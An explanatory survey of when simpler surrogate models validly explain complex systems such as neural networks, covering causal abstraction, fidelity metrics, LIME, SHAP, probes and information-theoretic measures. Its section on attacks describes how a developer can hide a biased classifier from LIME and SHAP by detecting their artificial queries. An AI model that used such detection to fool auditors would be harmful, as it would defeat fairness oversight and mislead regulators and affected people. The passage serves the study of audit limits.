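# Computational explanations as surrogate models: when a simpler model validly explains a system

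## The system, the surrogate and the question of validity

A computational explanation is a simple model meant to explain how a more complicated system behaves. Researchers call the simple model a surrogate. A short decision tree can stand in for a random forest, which pools the output of many trees; the ideal gas law for a simulation that tracks every particle in a box; and a diagram of a few components for a neural network with billions of weights. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) defines a surrogate, as is usual in machine learning, as an interpretable prediction model that approximates a complex one and that people may read in its place if the two are similar enough. Most of the dispute is about what "similar enough" has to cover.

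### The system as a causal model

Comparing a system with its surrogate requires a common format for describing both. Most of the literature uses the structural causal model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed its standard form, which consists of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the external inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a small logic circuit. Each of its four inputs, A1 to A4, is 0 or 1. One gate computes B1, which is 1 when A1 and A2 are equal and 0 when they differ. Another gate computes B2 from A3 and A4 by the same rule, and a final gate applies the rule to B1 and B2 to get the output C. For the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the circuit gives B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

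A neural network fits the same format, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out. Its variables are its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), its equations are the operations of the layers, and its outside inputs are the prompts or images that users supply. The distribution over those inputs, called the exogenous distribution and written P_U, determines which behaviour needs explaining. For example, explaining a language model when P_U covers arithmetic prompts is a different problem from explaining the same model when P_U covers factual questions.

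An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its causes would have made it. In the logic circuit, forcing B2 to 1 while the inputs stay at 0, 0, 1, 0 changes C from 0 to 1. It also overrides the gate that normally computes B2, so A3 and A4 no longer have any effect. Experimenters can intervene on a neural network exactly, which is one reason so much of the work on validity uses networks rather than brains or economies.

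The causal format assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this view, but they acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject it. Some systems may also be impossible to write down as a causal model with a fixed input distribution, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* excludes those from its framework.

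### The surrogate and what it leaves out

A surrogate comes from an admissible class, the set of models the investigator will accept as explanations. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists decision trees, rule lists and sparse linear models as examples. For a neural network, the class may instead contain subgraphs of the network itself or linear functions of its activations. If the class contains only straight lines and the system's response curves sharply, even the best member fits badly, however much data is available. A very flexible class can fit the curve but may not explain it. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), engineers often pick neural networks or similarly flexible models as surrogates for their simulators, and the surrogates are then hard to understand too.

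The discrepancy is a number that measures how far the surrogate's answer lies from the system's. For numerical outputs it may be the squared difference. For probabilities it may be the total variation distance: if a spam filter assigns a message a probability of 0.8 of being spam and the surrogate assigns 0.7, the distance is 0.1. A single comparison settles little, so investigators take an average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes each explanation as a surrogate for answering a range of queries about the system. A query may be purely observational (what is the output on this input?) or interventional (what would the output be if this activation had the value v?). The surrogate's overall error is then

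error = average, over queries q, of D(system's answer to q, surrogate's answer to q),

where D is the discrepancy. The investigator decides which queries enter the average and with what weight, and many of the disagreements about validity turn out to be disagreements about that decision.

Interventional queries raise a further difficulty, because the surrogate's variables are rarely the system's own. An abstraction map supplies the translation. It is a rule that says which parts and states of the system correspond to which variables and values of the surrogate. Geiger, Harding and Icard construct one from a neural network with thirteen variables to the logic circuit above. The network's first hidden layer has four units. One computes x1 − x2 and its neighbour computes x2 − x1, with zero in place of any negative result, so the two units hold equal values exactly when x1 = x2. The map assigns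 this pair to B1 and reads B1 as 1 when the values match. It treats the other two units in the same way for B2. The next layer has no counterpart in the circuit at all, since it only carries out the step from B1 and B2 to C. (Which maps should count as legitimate is a separate and contested matter.)

The circuit has seven variables where the network has thirteen, yet it predicts the effect of every intervention that the map covers, so simplification does not always reduce accuracy. Simplification is also necessary. No surrogate could be more accurate than a copy of the system, which has zero discrepancy under every input and every intervention, but a copy adds nothing to its reader's understanding. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that in deep learning we already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts, because the weights and activation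 functions account for everything the network does, but that these facts do not provide understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats interpretability as a form of compression, and cites empirical work suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes two ways to simplify a system: choosing a level of detail, as when a physicist models a solid object as a point with mass, and removing factors that seem irrelevant, as when the physicist ignores friction. In both cases, the modeller assumes that each omitted detail does not matter for the behaviour under study. Such assumptions can be false, and assessing a surrogate's validity is largely a matter of working out how to check them.

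### Valid and merely plausible

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues ask, "Under what conditions is E a valid computational explanation of M under P_U?" Here M is the system, E is the surrogate and P_U is the input distribution. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues had asked a similar question earlier, about when a transparent algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of a network's known but opaque details. The 2026 question includes the input distribution and applies to simulators and processors as readily as to networks.

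On this wording, no surrogate is valid in itself. The ideal gas law may match a particle simulation well at low density and fail once the particles are crowded or cold, even though the law and the simulator are unchanged. The surrogate's target is the system, so its validity does not depend on whether it is true of the outside world. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that the process a network has learned may differ from the process that generated its training data. If a network has learned a wrong rule, a valid explanation of it will contain that rule.

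Validity also differs from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. Drawing on earlier work in natural language processing, Méloux and colleagues note that users often prefer a convincing explanation even when it is incomplete or misleading. They therefore reject human judgment as a substitute for a known correct answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a language model from Google, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over each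 sentence. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the conventional 5 per cent threshold, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy, even though the network had never learned anything about sentiment. The correlations alone are weak evidence of a deep problem, because the experimenters deliberately skipped the statistical correction for testing many components at once, which would probably remove them. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but typical of what a random network produces.

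### A worked example

Méloux and colleagues include a small system in their tests that shows how a surrogate can match every output and still be wrong inside. Leave aside random noise. The system takes a number x, doubles it to get m, and adds 3 to get z:

m = 2x, then z = m + 3.

The surrogate has the same variables in the same order, but different equations:

m = 3x, then z = (2/3)m + 3.

The surrogate's equation for z cancels the error in its equation for m, because two thirds of 3x is 2x. Both models therefore give z = 2x + 3. At x = 2, z is 7 in both, although m is 4 in the system and 6 in the surrogate.

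Comparing the two models' outputs gives a discrepancy of zero. Testing more inputs will not distinguish the models, since the outputs agree for every x and hence under every P_U. Checking how the output responds to changes in the input will not distinguish them either, because z rises by 2 in both models whenever x rises by 1.

The investigator could instead look inside the system, often with a linear probe, which is a linear function fitted to the system's internal state to see whether some quantity can be read from it. A probe that multiplies the system's m by 1.5 recovers the surrogate's m without error, so by this test the surrogate's intermediate variable is present in the system. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a probe would do equally well if the surrogate had m = 5x or m = −x, which are also linear functions of the system's m.

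If the investigator holds x at 2 and sets m to 6 in both models, the system gives 6 + 3 = 9, while the surrogate gives 4 + 3 = 7. In general, if the investigator sets m to a, the outputs differ by a/3. Someone who uses the surrogate to control the system and wants z to equal 9 will therefore set m to 9, and the system will give 12.

| Run, with x = 2 | m in system | z in system | m in surrogate | z in surrogate |
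|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| m set to 6 in both | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| m set to 0 in both | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| m copied from each model's own run at x = 5 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

The bottom rows of the table show that some interventions fail to distinguish the two models. Setting an internal variable to zero, a common way to switch it off, leaves the models in agreement here. So does an interchange intervention, in which the experimenter copies an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. Each model receives its own value of m from the run at x = 5, and the surrogate's second equation again cancels the error. Méloux and colleagues found that a standard score based on interchange interventions misses this case.

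Rejecting the surrogate depends on assuming that m means the same quantity in both models. If it does, the values of m, 4 in the system and 6 in the surrogate, already show a mismatch. Comparing outputs or using a linear probe does not detect this mismatch, but the intervention turns it into a difference in z. Without the assumption, the surrogate's m could be read as one and a half times the system's, and the disagreement would disappear.

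These tests fall on different rungs of Pearl's ladder of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* applies the ladder with association (what goes with what) as the lowest rung, intervention (what happens if we set this) as the next, and counterfactual (what would have happened in this case had something been different) as the highest. Matching outputs and successful probes are evidence of association, however many inputs they cover, while setting m to 6 is an intervention.

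The main accounts of validity require different kinds of evidence. On a purely behavioural account, a surrogate is valid if it gives the system's outputs on inputs from P_U. Researchers who study representations also want to find the surrogate's variables, or the same structure of information, in the system's internal states. Those who look for circuits want a subgraph that reproduces a behaviour when they ablate the rest of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two underlying tests: whether the behaviour disappears without a component (necessity) and whether it occurs with only that component active (sufficiency). Under causal abstraction, a surrogate is valid if matched interventions on the surrogate and the system have matching effects. Others want a guarantee as well as a score, which could be a proof that covers every input, a bound on the error, or a statistical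 certificate like those Asiaee (2026) develops for causal claims about networks in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. Pragmatists reply that validity depends on what the explanation is for. On this view, the surrogate with m = 3x would work for someone who only wants to predict z, but not for someone who wants to control z through m.

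## Agreement on inputs and outputs

The behavioural account of validity is the least demanding because it concerns only outputs. On this view, an explanation is a compact description of what the system does, not how it does it. Engineers have long worked this way in system identification. They record a machine's inputs and outputs, fit equations to the data, and keep the equations that best predict new data. Méloux and colleagues place symbolic regression, the automated search for formulas that fit data, in the same tradition. They also include docking, in which modellers accept two agent-based simulations as equivalent if both reproduce the same aggregate patterns.

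The account has several advantages. It requires no access to the system's internals, so it can be used on proprietary systems where outsiders can at most submit inputs and read the results. It applies to random forests, neural networks and particle simulations. It also makes a surrogate easy to refute. An investigator can run the surrogate and the system on inputs that were not used to fit the surrogate and count the disagreements, without first settling which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other.

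For some purposes, the outputs are enough. An auditor can check whether a lender's model refuses one group more often than another by comparing its decisions, without knowing how the model works. Engineers replace slow simulators with fast emulators to try many designs and run automatic optimisation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* treats every simulator, whatever its inner workings, as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

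### Measuring the gap

For a deterministic system with numerical outputs, the usual measure is the mean squared error. Suppose the system gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs and the surrogate gives 2, 5, 6 and 7. The squared errors are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so their mean is 0.5. Whether 0.5 is small depends on the units. The coefficient of determination, R², removes the units by dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the system's outputs and subtracting the result from 1. The variance here is 5, so R² = 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9, which means the surrogate accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. Both measures average over inputs, so a surrogate can score well and still be badly wrong on a few rare inputs.

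When a system is random, investigators compare distributions of outputs rather than individual outputs. If the system's output is a fair coin toss, a surrogate that tosses its own fair coin matches it only half the time, even though it describes the system perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of the system's probabilities to the surrogate's, and it becomes infinite if the surrogate assigns zero probability to an output that the system sometimes produces. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a related measure that is symmetric and always finite. The maximum mean discrepancy can be estimated directly from samples, without a formula for either distribution.

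Pooling the outputs over all inputs can hide errors. Let x be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the system output x while the surrogate outputs 1 − x. Both models output 0 and 1 equally often, so every divergence between the pooled distributions is zero, although the surrogate is wrong on every input. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, one of the measures that Méloux and colleagues review, would detect this because it tests whether the errors depend on the input, and here the error, 2x − 1, depends entirely on x. The criterion would not detect a surrogate whose output is always 3 too high, because that error is the same for every input.

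With systems that change over time, the timing of events matters too. In a simulation of foxes and rabbits, for example, the rabbits might peak every ten years, and a surrogate might produce peaks of the right height but a year late. Squared error along the trajectory penalises this delay heavily. Dynamic time warping largely ignores it, because it stretches and compresses the time axis to align the two curves as closely as possible. The surrogate would also score well on a comparison of dominant frequencies, because its cycle has the right length, or of autocorrelations, which measure how strongly each state predicts later ones. Squared error suits someone setting next year's hunting quota, but the other measures may reasonably be preferred for explaining why the populations cycle at all.

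All these scores tend to improve as the surrogate becomes more complicated, so statisticians add a penalty for complexity. One example is Mallows' Cp, for which lower is better:

Cp = RSS/σ² − n + 2p,

where RSS is the sum of the squared errors, σ² is an estimate of the noise variance, n is the number of data points and p is the number of adjustable parameters. Take n = 20 and σ² = 1. A straight line (p = 2) with an RSS of 30 scores 30 − 20 + 4 = 14. A quadratic curve (p = 3) brings the RSS down to 18 and scores 4. A seventh-degree polynomial (p = 8) brings it down further, to 14, but scores 14 − 20 + 16 = 10. The quadratic wins, even though the polynomial fits more closely.

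The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. In the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the penalty per parameter grows with the logarithm of the number of data points, so BIC favours simpler surrogates than AIC does when there is a lot of data. Under the minimum description length principle (MDL), the best surrogate is the one with the shortest combined description of the surrogate and the corrections to its predictions.

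These penalties suit explanation poorly. Statisticians designed them largely to stop models from fitting the noise in a limited sample, but someone explaining a deterministic network has no noise to estimate and can often query the network as many times as they like. To apply Cp, Méloux and colleagues had to estimate σ² from a linear fit between the surrogate's predictions and the system's outputs, and they counted two parameters for every variable in the surrogate. A parameter count also doesn't reliably indicate whether a person can follow the result.

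### Matching the response to changed inputs

A stricter version of the account also requires the surrogate to respond to changes in the inputs as the system does. A surrogate that matches the system exactly on every possible input already meets this requirement, but the requirement matters when agreement is approximate or when some combinations of inputs never occur under P_U. If two inputs always rise and fall together, a surrogate can rely on the wrong one and make no errors until someone changes one input and holds the other fixed.

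Sobol indices measure how much of the variance in the output comes from each input. For input i the index is

S_i = Var(E[output | input i]) / Var(output).

In the system y = 2a + b, the inputs a and b are independent and each has variance 1. The variance of y is 4 + 1 = 5, so a has an index of 0.8 and b an index of 0.2. The higher-order indices, which measure interactions between inputs, are zero. A surrogate passes if its indices are close to these. But the surrogate y = 2a − b has exactly the same indices, because variance does not depend on the direction of an effect.

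Infidelity detects the wrong sign. The experimenter perturbs a single input u by random amounts δ, uses the surrogate's weights φ to predict how the output of the system M will change, and averages the squared error of the predictions:

infidelity = average over δ of (δ · φ − [M(u) − M(u − δ)])².

Raising b by 1 raises the system's output by 1, but the surrogate, with weights 2 and −1, predicts a fall of 1. The squared error for that perturbation is therefore 4.

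Relational fidelity is the correlation, over many pairs of inputs, between the difference in the system's outputs and the difference in the surrogate's. In the example it is 0.6, and a perfect surrogate would score 1. Correlation is insensitive to scale, so a surrogate whose outputs were all ten times too large would also score 1. If the investigator draws the two members of each pair independently, then in a large sample the score is the ordinary correlation between the system's outputs and the surrogate's, so it adds little to a direct comparison.

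These tests have a more practical role in engineering. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* recommends sensitivity analysis over the full input range to find the dominant variables and check that the emulator is physically realistic, then local analysis around failures or promising designs. It also warns that explanation methods built for ordinary machine learning often work poorly on the strongly correlated inputs found in engineering.

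### Global and local surrogates in explainable AI

Output agreement has been the working standard for much of explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models' predictions understandable. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish fitting a surrogate from training a readable model in the first place and from producing an explanation without a second model.

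A global surrogate covers all the system's inputs. The investigator runs the system on a set of inputs and trains a simple model, often a decision tree, to predict the system's outputs, including its mistakes. The investigator then measures fidelity, for instance as the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the system agree. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example in which a decision tree with seven leaves, equivalent to seven if-then rules, reaches a fidelity of 92 per cent.

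Most complicated systems do not follow seven rules everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining one prediction at a time with a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). For a text classifier it works as follows:

1. Represent the document as a list of its words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent.
2. Delete words at random to produce many altered documents, and record the probability that the classifier assigns to each.
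3. Give each altered document a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²). The weight is 1 at the original, about 0.37 at distance σ and about 0.02 at distance 2σ.
4. Fit a linear model that uses at most K words and matches the classifier best on the weighted documents.

The fitted model g minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier, z is an altered document, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Here Ω is zero if g uses K words or fewer and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly is computationally intractable, so LIME chooses them with a standard approximation and then fits their weights.

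Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned from message headers, which could not be seen from its accuracy. The example supports the use of local surrogates, since agreement with the classifier in a small neighbourhood around one post was enough to expose the fault.

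The same paper describes two limits of the method. A classifier that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro" cannot be explained by which patches of the image are present. If the system's response is strongly nonlinear even near the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful there. The user can at least measure how poor the fit is on the altered samples.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a credit model uses only income and age, and its average output is 0.3. Fixing an applicant's income while age varies raises the average to 0.5. Fixing only age raises it to 0.4, and fixing both gives the applicant's actual score of 0.8. Income adds 0.2 when fixed first and 0.4 when fixed after age, so its share is the mean, 0.3. Age's share, calculated the same way, is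 0.2. The shares add up to 0.5, the difference between the applicant's score and the average output.

SHAP is a local surrogate too, because the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression over all subsets of the features. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard et al., 2021) compares SHAP's weights with LIME's. With four features, SHAP's formula gives a weight of 1/4 to each subset that keeps one feature or three, and 1/8 to each subset that keeps two. LIME would give little weight to a version of the input that keeps only one of the four features, because it is far from the original. In practice, KernelSHAP, the regression-based form of the method, relies on approximations, including the assumption that the features are independent.

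Two methods that fit different neighbourhoods can disagree even when both work correctly. Poyiadzi and colleagues show LIME and KernelSHAP, on their default settings, giving conflicting explanations for the same prediction by a random forest. They complain that researchers proposed solutions before defining the problem, and that practitioners have no way to choose between the results. A request to explain a prediction doesn't specify which nearby inputs the surrogate has to get right, so high fidelity on one method's samples cannot determine which explanation to use.

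### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A local surrogate gains accuracy by covering a smaller region of inputs. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of that region coverage and study how it trades off against fidelity and complexity. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose one point to explain, and drew circles of different sizes around it. In each circle they sampled 2,000 points, classified them with the network, and fitted a logistic regression to the results, which separates the classes with a straight line.

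Shrinking the circle from its largest size improved the surrogate's fit until its fidelity and coefficients nearly stopped changing. The explanation also changed, because the first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle but negative in the smaller ones. As a check against sampling accidents, 500 surrogates were fitted at each radius, each to a fresh draw of 200 points. The average coefficient still changed sign as the radius grew, and fidelity generally declined.

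When the surrogates were decision trees of no fixed size, smaller regions needed simpler trees. On a diabetes dataset with more features, smaller neighbourhoods generally allowed higher accuracy for the same strength of complexity penalty. A simple surrogate can therefore be accurate over a small region, but covering a wider region means accepting errors or extra complexity. High fidelity is easy to achieve over a tiny region, but it is nearly worthless because the explanation does not cover cases outside it.

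The change of sign is the more troubling finding because the same feature can count in favour at one radius and against at another. A local explanation is therefore incomplete unless it includes its radius. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend that users look at a range of radii instead of trusting a default. Most of their evidence comes from toy problems, and they acknowledge that a sphere is a crude neighbourhood and that systems with many inputs would need far more samples.

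### Equifinality

The oldest objection to relying on output agreement is that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, which modellers call equifinality. The surrogate with m = 3x is a minimal example, since it passes every output and response test. Méloux and colleagues tested output and response measures on systems with known explanations and could not reliably identify the wrong surrogates with either kind. They conclude that both are useful diagnostics but poor criteria of validity.

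A defender can answer that the objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions, because it assumes an interest in mechanisms. This answer works as long as the inputs stay within the range the investigator tested, but surrogates that fit well there often fail on new kinds of input.

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many models with nearly equal accuracy that rely on different features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* treats this as an opportunity, because a developer can pick the simplest or fairest of these models with little or no loss of accuracy. That is sound advice for choosing a model to deploy, but it does not help someone who has to explain a model already in use. If many simple models match the system's outputs about equally well, fitting one of them does not reveal which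 features the system uses.

### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues against surrogates altogether in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She says an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the system 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

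Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted much of Rudin's premise. They wrote that complete faithfulness is often impossible short of a full description of the model, and asked only for faithfulness near the input in question. Anyone who can query the system can also check whether the surrogate agrees with it on a particular case by running both. Engineers want an emulator accurate enough to make the simulator unnecessary, so for them that side of Rudin's dilemma looks more like a goal.

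Rudin's second argument is harder to answer, because it applies even when the outputs agree. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can use such a correlation to predict the scores well and still misrepresent how the tool computes them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" and reserving the word "explanation" for accounts of what the original model computes.

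A response test could in principle settle the matter by changing one feature while holding the rest fixed, but the tester must be able to submit chosen inputs. Without that access, Rudin's change of vocabulary seems right. A summary of a tool's decisions may still be evidence of unequal outcomes, which are a legitimate concern whether or not the tool uses race as an input.

Rudin recommends using interpretable models from the start. Her best evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Where such a model exists, there is little reason to use a black box with a surrogate. This advice is less useful to someone who needs to understand a fluid simulation or a large neural network for which nobody has found an interpretable equivalent.

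### Attacks on local surrogates

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can hide a discriminatory model from both methods. The developer combines a biased classifier, a harmless classifier and a detector. LIME and SHAP query the system on altered inputs, which tend to look unlike real data, and the detector learns to recognise them. The system then uses the harmless classifier for inputs the detector flags and the biased one for the rest. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the experiments tested predictions of income and re-arrest, and the trick deceived both methods with little loss of predictive accuracy.

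The attack exploits the choice of inputs. The surrogate may be perfectly accurate on the altered inputs, because the system really does behave harmlessly there, but that agreement is not evidence about P_U. An auditor could avoid triggering the detector by querying the system only on realistic cases, but this brings back the problem that Rudin raised. If race and criminal record are correlated among real defendants, an auditor may not be able to tell from realistic cases which of them the model uses, and a detector can spot the artificial inputs that would separate them.

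Later work has improved the defences, but they are still incomplete. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the original experiment on COMPAS data and then tested combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which detected the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. A developer who expected such a combination might train a detector against it. Fairwashing is the practice of making an unfair model look fair through its explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also reports a 2022 proof by Aïvodji and colleagues that fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model directly. The 2026 paper treats this as a limit on what such explanations can guarantee, but still considers them useful in practical audits.

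### When a local explanation is informative

Even an accurate local explanation may convey little. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the set of functions the system might be, given what the recipient already knows. Learning the system's prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the remaining set. Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

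By this definition, the gradient of the system at a point (its slope in every direction) is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the system is differentiable, because functions with the same value and slope at one point can differ almost arbitrarily elsewhere. SHAP values are also uninformative about decision trees in general. Gradients become informative if the system is also known to have small slopes and curvature, and SHAP values do if the trees are known to be shallow.

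The result on gradients concerns the exact slope at a point, which LIME only approximates from a neighbourhood. The result also depends on the recipient knowing little about the model. A trained model may be much smoother than differentiability requires. An explanation of it would then be more informative, but only to a recipient who has reason to believe the model is smooth.

Günther and colleagues therefore suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. An auditor could test such a guarantee by sampling inputs from the region. They doubt that, without such additions, current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation.

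## Agreement with the information in internal states

Many different surrogates can match a system's outputs, so some researchers also look inside the system for a surrogate's variables. On this representational account, a surrogate is valid only if the system's internal states encode the surrogate's variables. Suppose a surrogate explains a language model's choice between "is" and "are" with a variable for whether the subject is singular or plural. If no combination of the model's activations distinguishes singular from plural subjects, the surrogate is invalid, however well it predicts the verb. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares examining internal states in this way to the history of cognitive science, where researchers took up brain imaging because behavioural data alone could not decide between theories.

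### Probes

The usual tool is the probe, as in the earlier example with m = 2x. Fitting and testing one takes four steps:

1. Choose a variable from the surrogate and collect inputs for which its value is known.
2. Run the system on each input and record the activations h at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a simple function, usually linear, that predicts the variable from h on some of the inputs. The system's own weights stay fixed.
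4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining inputs.

For a yes-or-no variable, the probe is typically a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations h, w · h + b, and converts it into a probability. The weights w define a direction in activation space along which the two answers separate. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers have used probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences, factual associations, and the correct answer when the model then gave a false one.

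The method depends on using simple probes. A deterministic network cannot add information about its input, so the raw input always contains at least as much as any later layer. A powerful enough probe could compute the variable from the raw input itself, and we would then learn nothing about the system from its success. A linear probe tests whether the system has made the variable easy to read, which matters because the next layer also begins with linear operations.

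A probe's high accuracy doesn't mean that the variable accounts for much of what the layer contains. If a layer has 100 independent activations of equal variance and the variable is one of them, a probe can read it perfectly even though it explains only 1 per cent of the layer's variation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends also fitting models in the opposite direction, from the property to the activations. It calls these models encoding probes and notes that neuroscientists have long used the same approach on brains. In the example, an encoding probe would have an R² of 0.01, which shows how much of the variation the variable leaves unexplained.

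### Representational similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares the internal states of the system and the surrogate without fitting a probe. The investigator picks a set of inputs and measures the distance between the system's states for each pair of inputs. The same calculation on the surrogate's states gives a second list of distances, and the score is the correlation between the two lists.

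For example, suppose a system's states for three inputs, A, B and C, are (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). The distances are 5 between A and B, 5 between B and C, and 10 between A and C. A surrogate that assigns the inputs the values 1, 2 and 3 has corresponding distances of 1, 1 and 2, so the correlation between the system's distances and the surrogate's is 1. A surrogate that assigns them 1, 3 and 2 has distances of 2, 1 and 1, and the correlation is −0.5.

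The method is convenient when nobody knows which activations correspond to which variables, because distances do not depend on how the axes are labelled or rotated. This also makes it a coarse test. Multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged, so the surrogate with m = 3x from the chain example passes. Each distance also combines all the activations, so a variable that strongly affects the output but accounts for little of the layer's variance hardly changes the score.

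### The information bottleneck

Neither method penalises a surrogate for keeping too much. A surrogate that copied every activation would pass both. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed around 2000, adds a cost for everything retained. Let X be the input, Y the output and T the summary of X that the surrogate keeps. The best T minimises

I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y).

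The mutual information I(A; B) is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about B after learning A. The first term therefore measures how much information T contains about the input, the second measures how much it contains about the output, and β sets their relative weight.

Suppose the input is two independent fair coin flips, a and b, and the system outputs a. With β = 2, keeping both flips scores 2 − 2 = 0, keeping only a scores 1 − 2 = −1, and keeping nothing scores 0. The lowest score is best, so the preferred summary keeps only a. With β = 0.5, the scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the preferred summary keeps nothing. The result therefore depends on the investigator's choice of β.

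Mutual information is also blind to the difference between causes and correlates. Change the input distribution so that b always equals a. The system still computes its output from a alone, but b now predicts the output perfectly, and the summaries "a" and "b" both score −1. The causal information bottleneck, a recent variant by Simoes and colleagues, repairs this by replacing I(T; Y) with

H(Y) − H(Y | do(T)),

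where H(Y) is the uncertainty in the output and H(Y | do(T)) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone sets T. Setting a fixes the output, so the difference is 1 bit and the score is still −1. Setting b leaves the output following a, so the difference is 0 and the score rises to 1.

Both versions are hard to apply to real networks. If different inputs always produce different activations, each layer's activations determine the input, and I(X; T) takes the same value in every layer. Researchers have to group activations into bins before the measure can distinguish between layers, and the result depends on the bins they choose. Méloux and colleagues tried both scores on systems with known explanations and found high error even for the correct explanations.

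### Information that the system does not use

The main objection to the representational account is that a system can contain information without using it. An image classifier that recognises cats may encode the background colour in several layers even if that colour never affects its output.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested how often probes detect a property that a model does not need for its task. They trained some models on language tasks in which a particular property, such as the tense of the verb or the number of the subject, could not help, and others on tasks in which it was useful. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This remained true when the models learned their word representations from scratch, so pretrained representations could not be the only source of the property. The paper also includes artificial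 tasks in which the experimenters control whether a property is irrelevant to the decision, partly accounts for it or fully accounts for it.

Within a single run, a model's internal state can also contain information that the model doesn't act on. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a model's yes-or-no answers to questions, such as whether one event causes another, with the output of a linear probe on the same hidden state. The experimenters pair each question with its reverse and keep both in the same part of the data, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising which events occurred together. The paper concludes in its subtitle that language models can encode the direction of a causal relation without expressing it in their answers.

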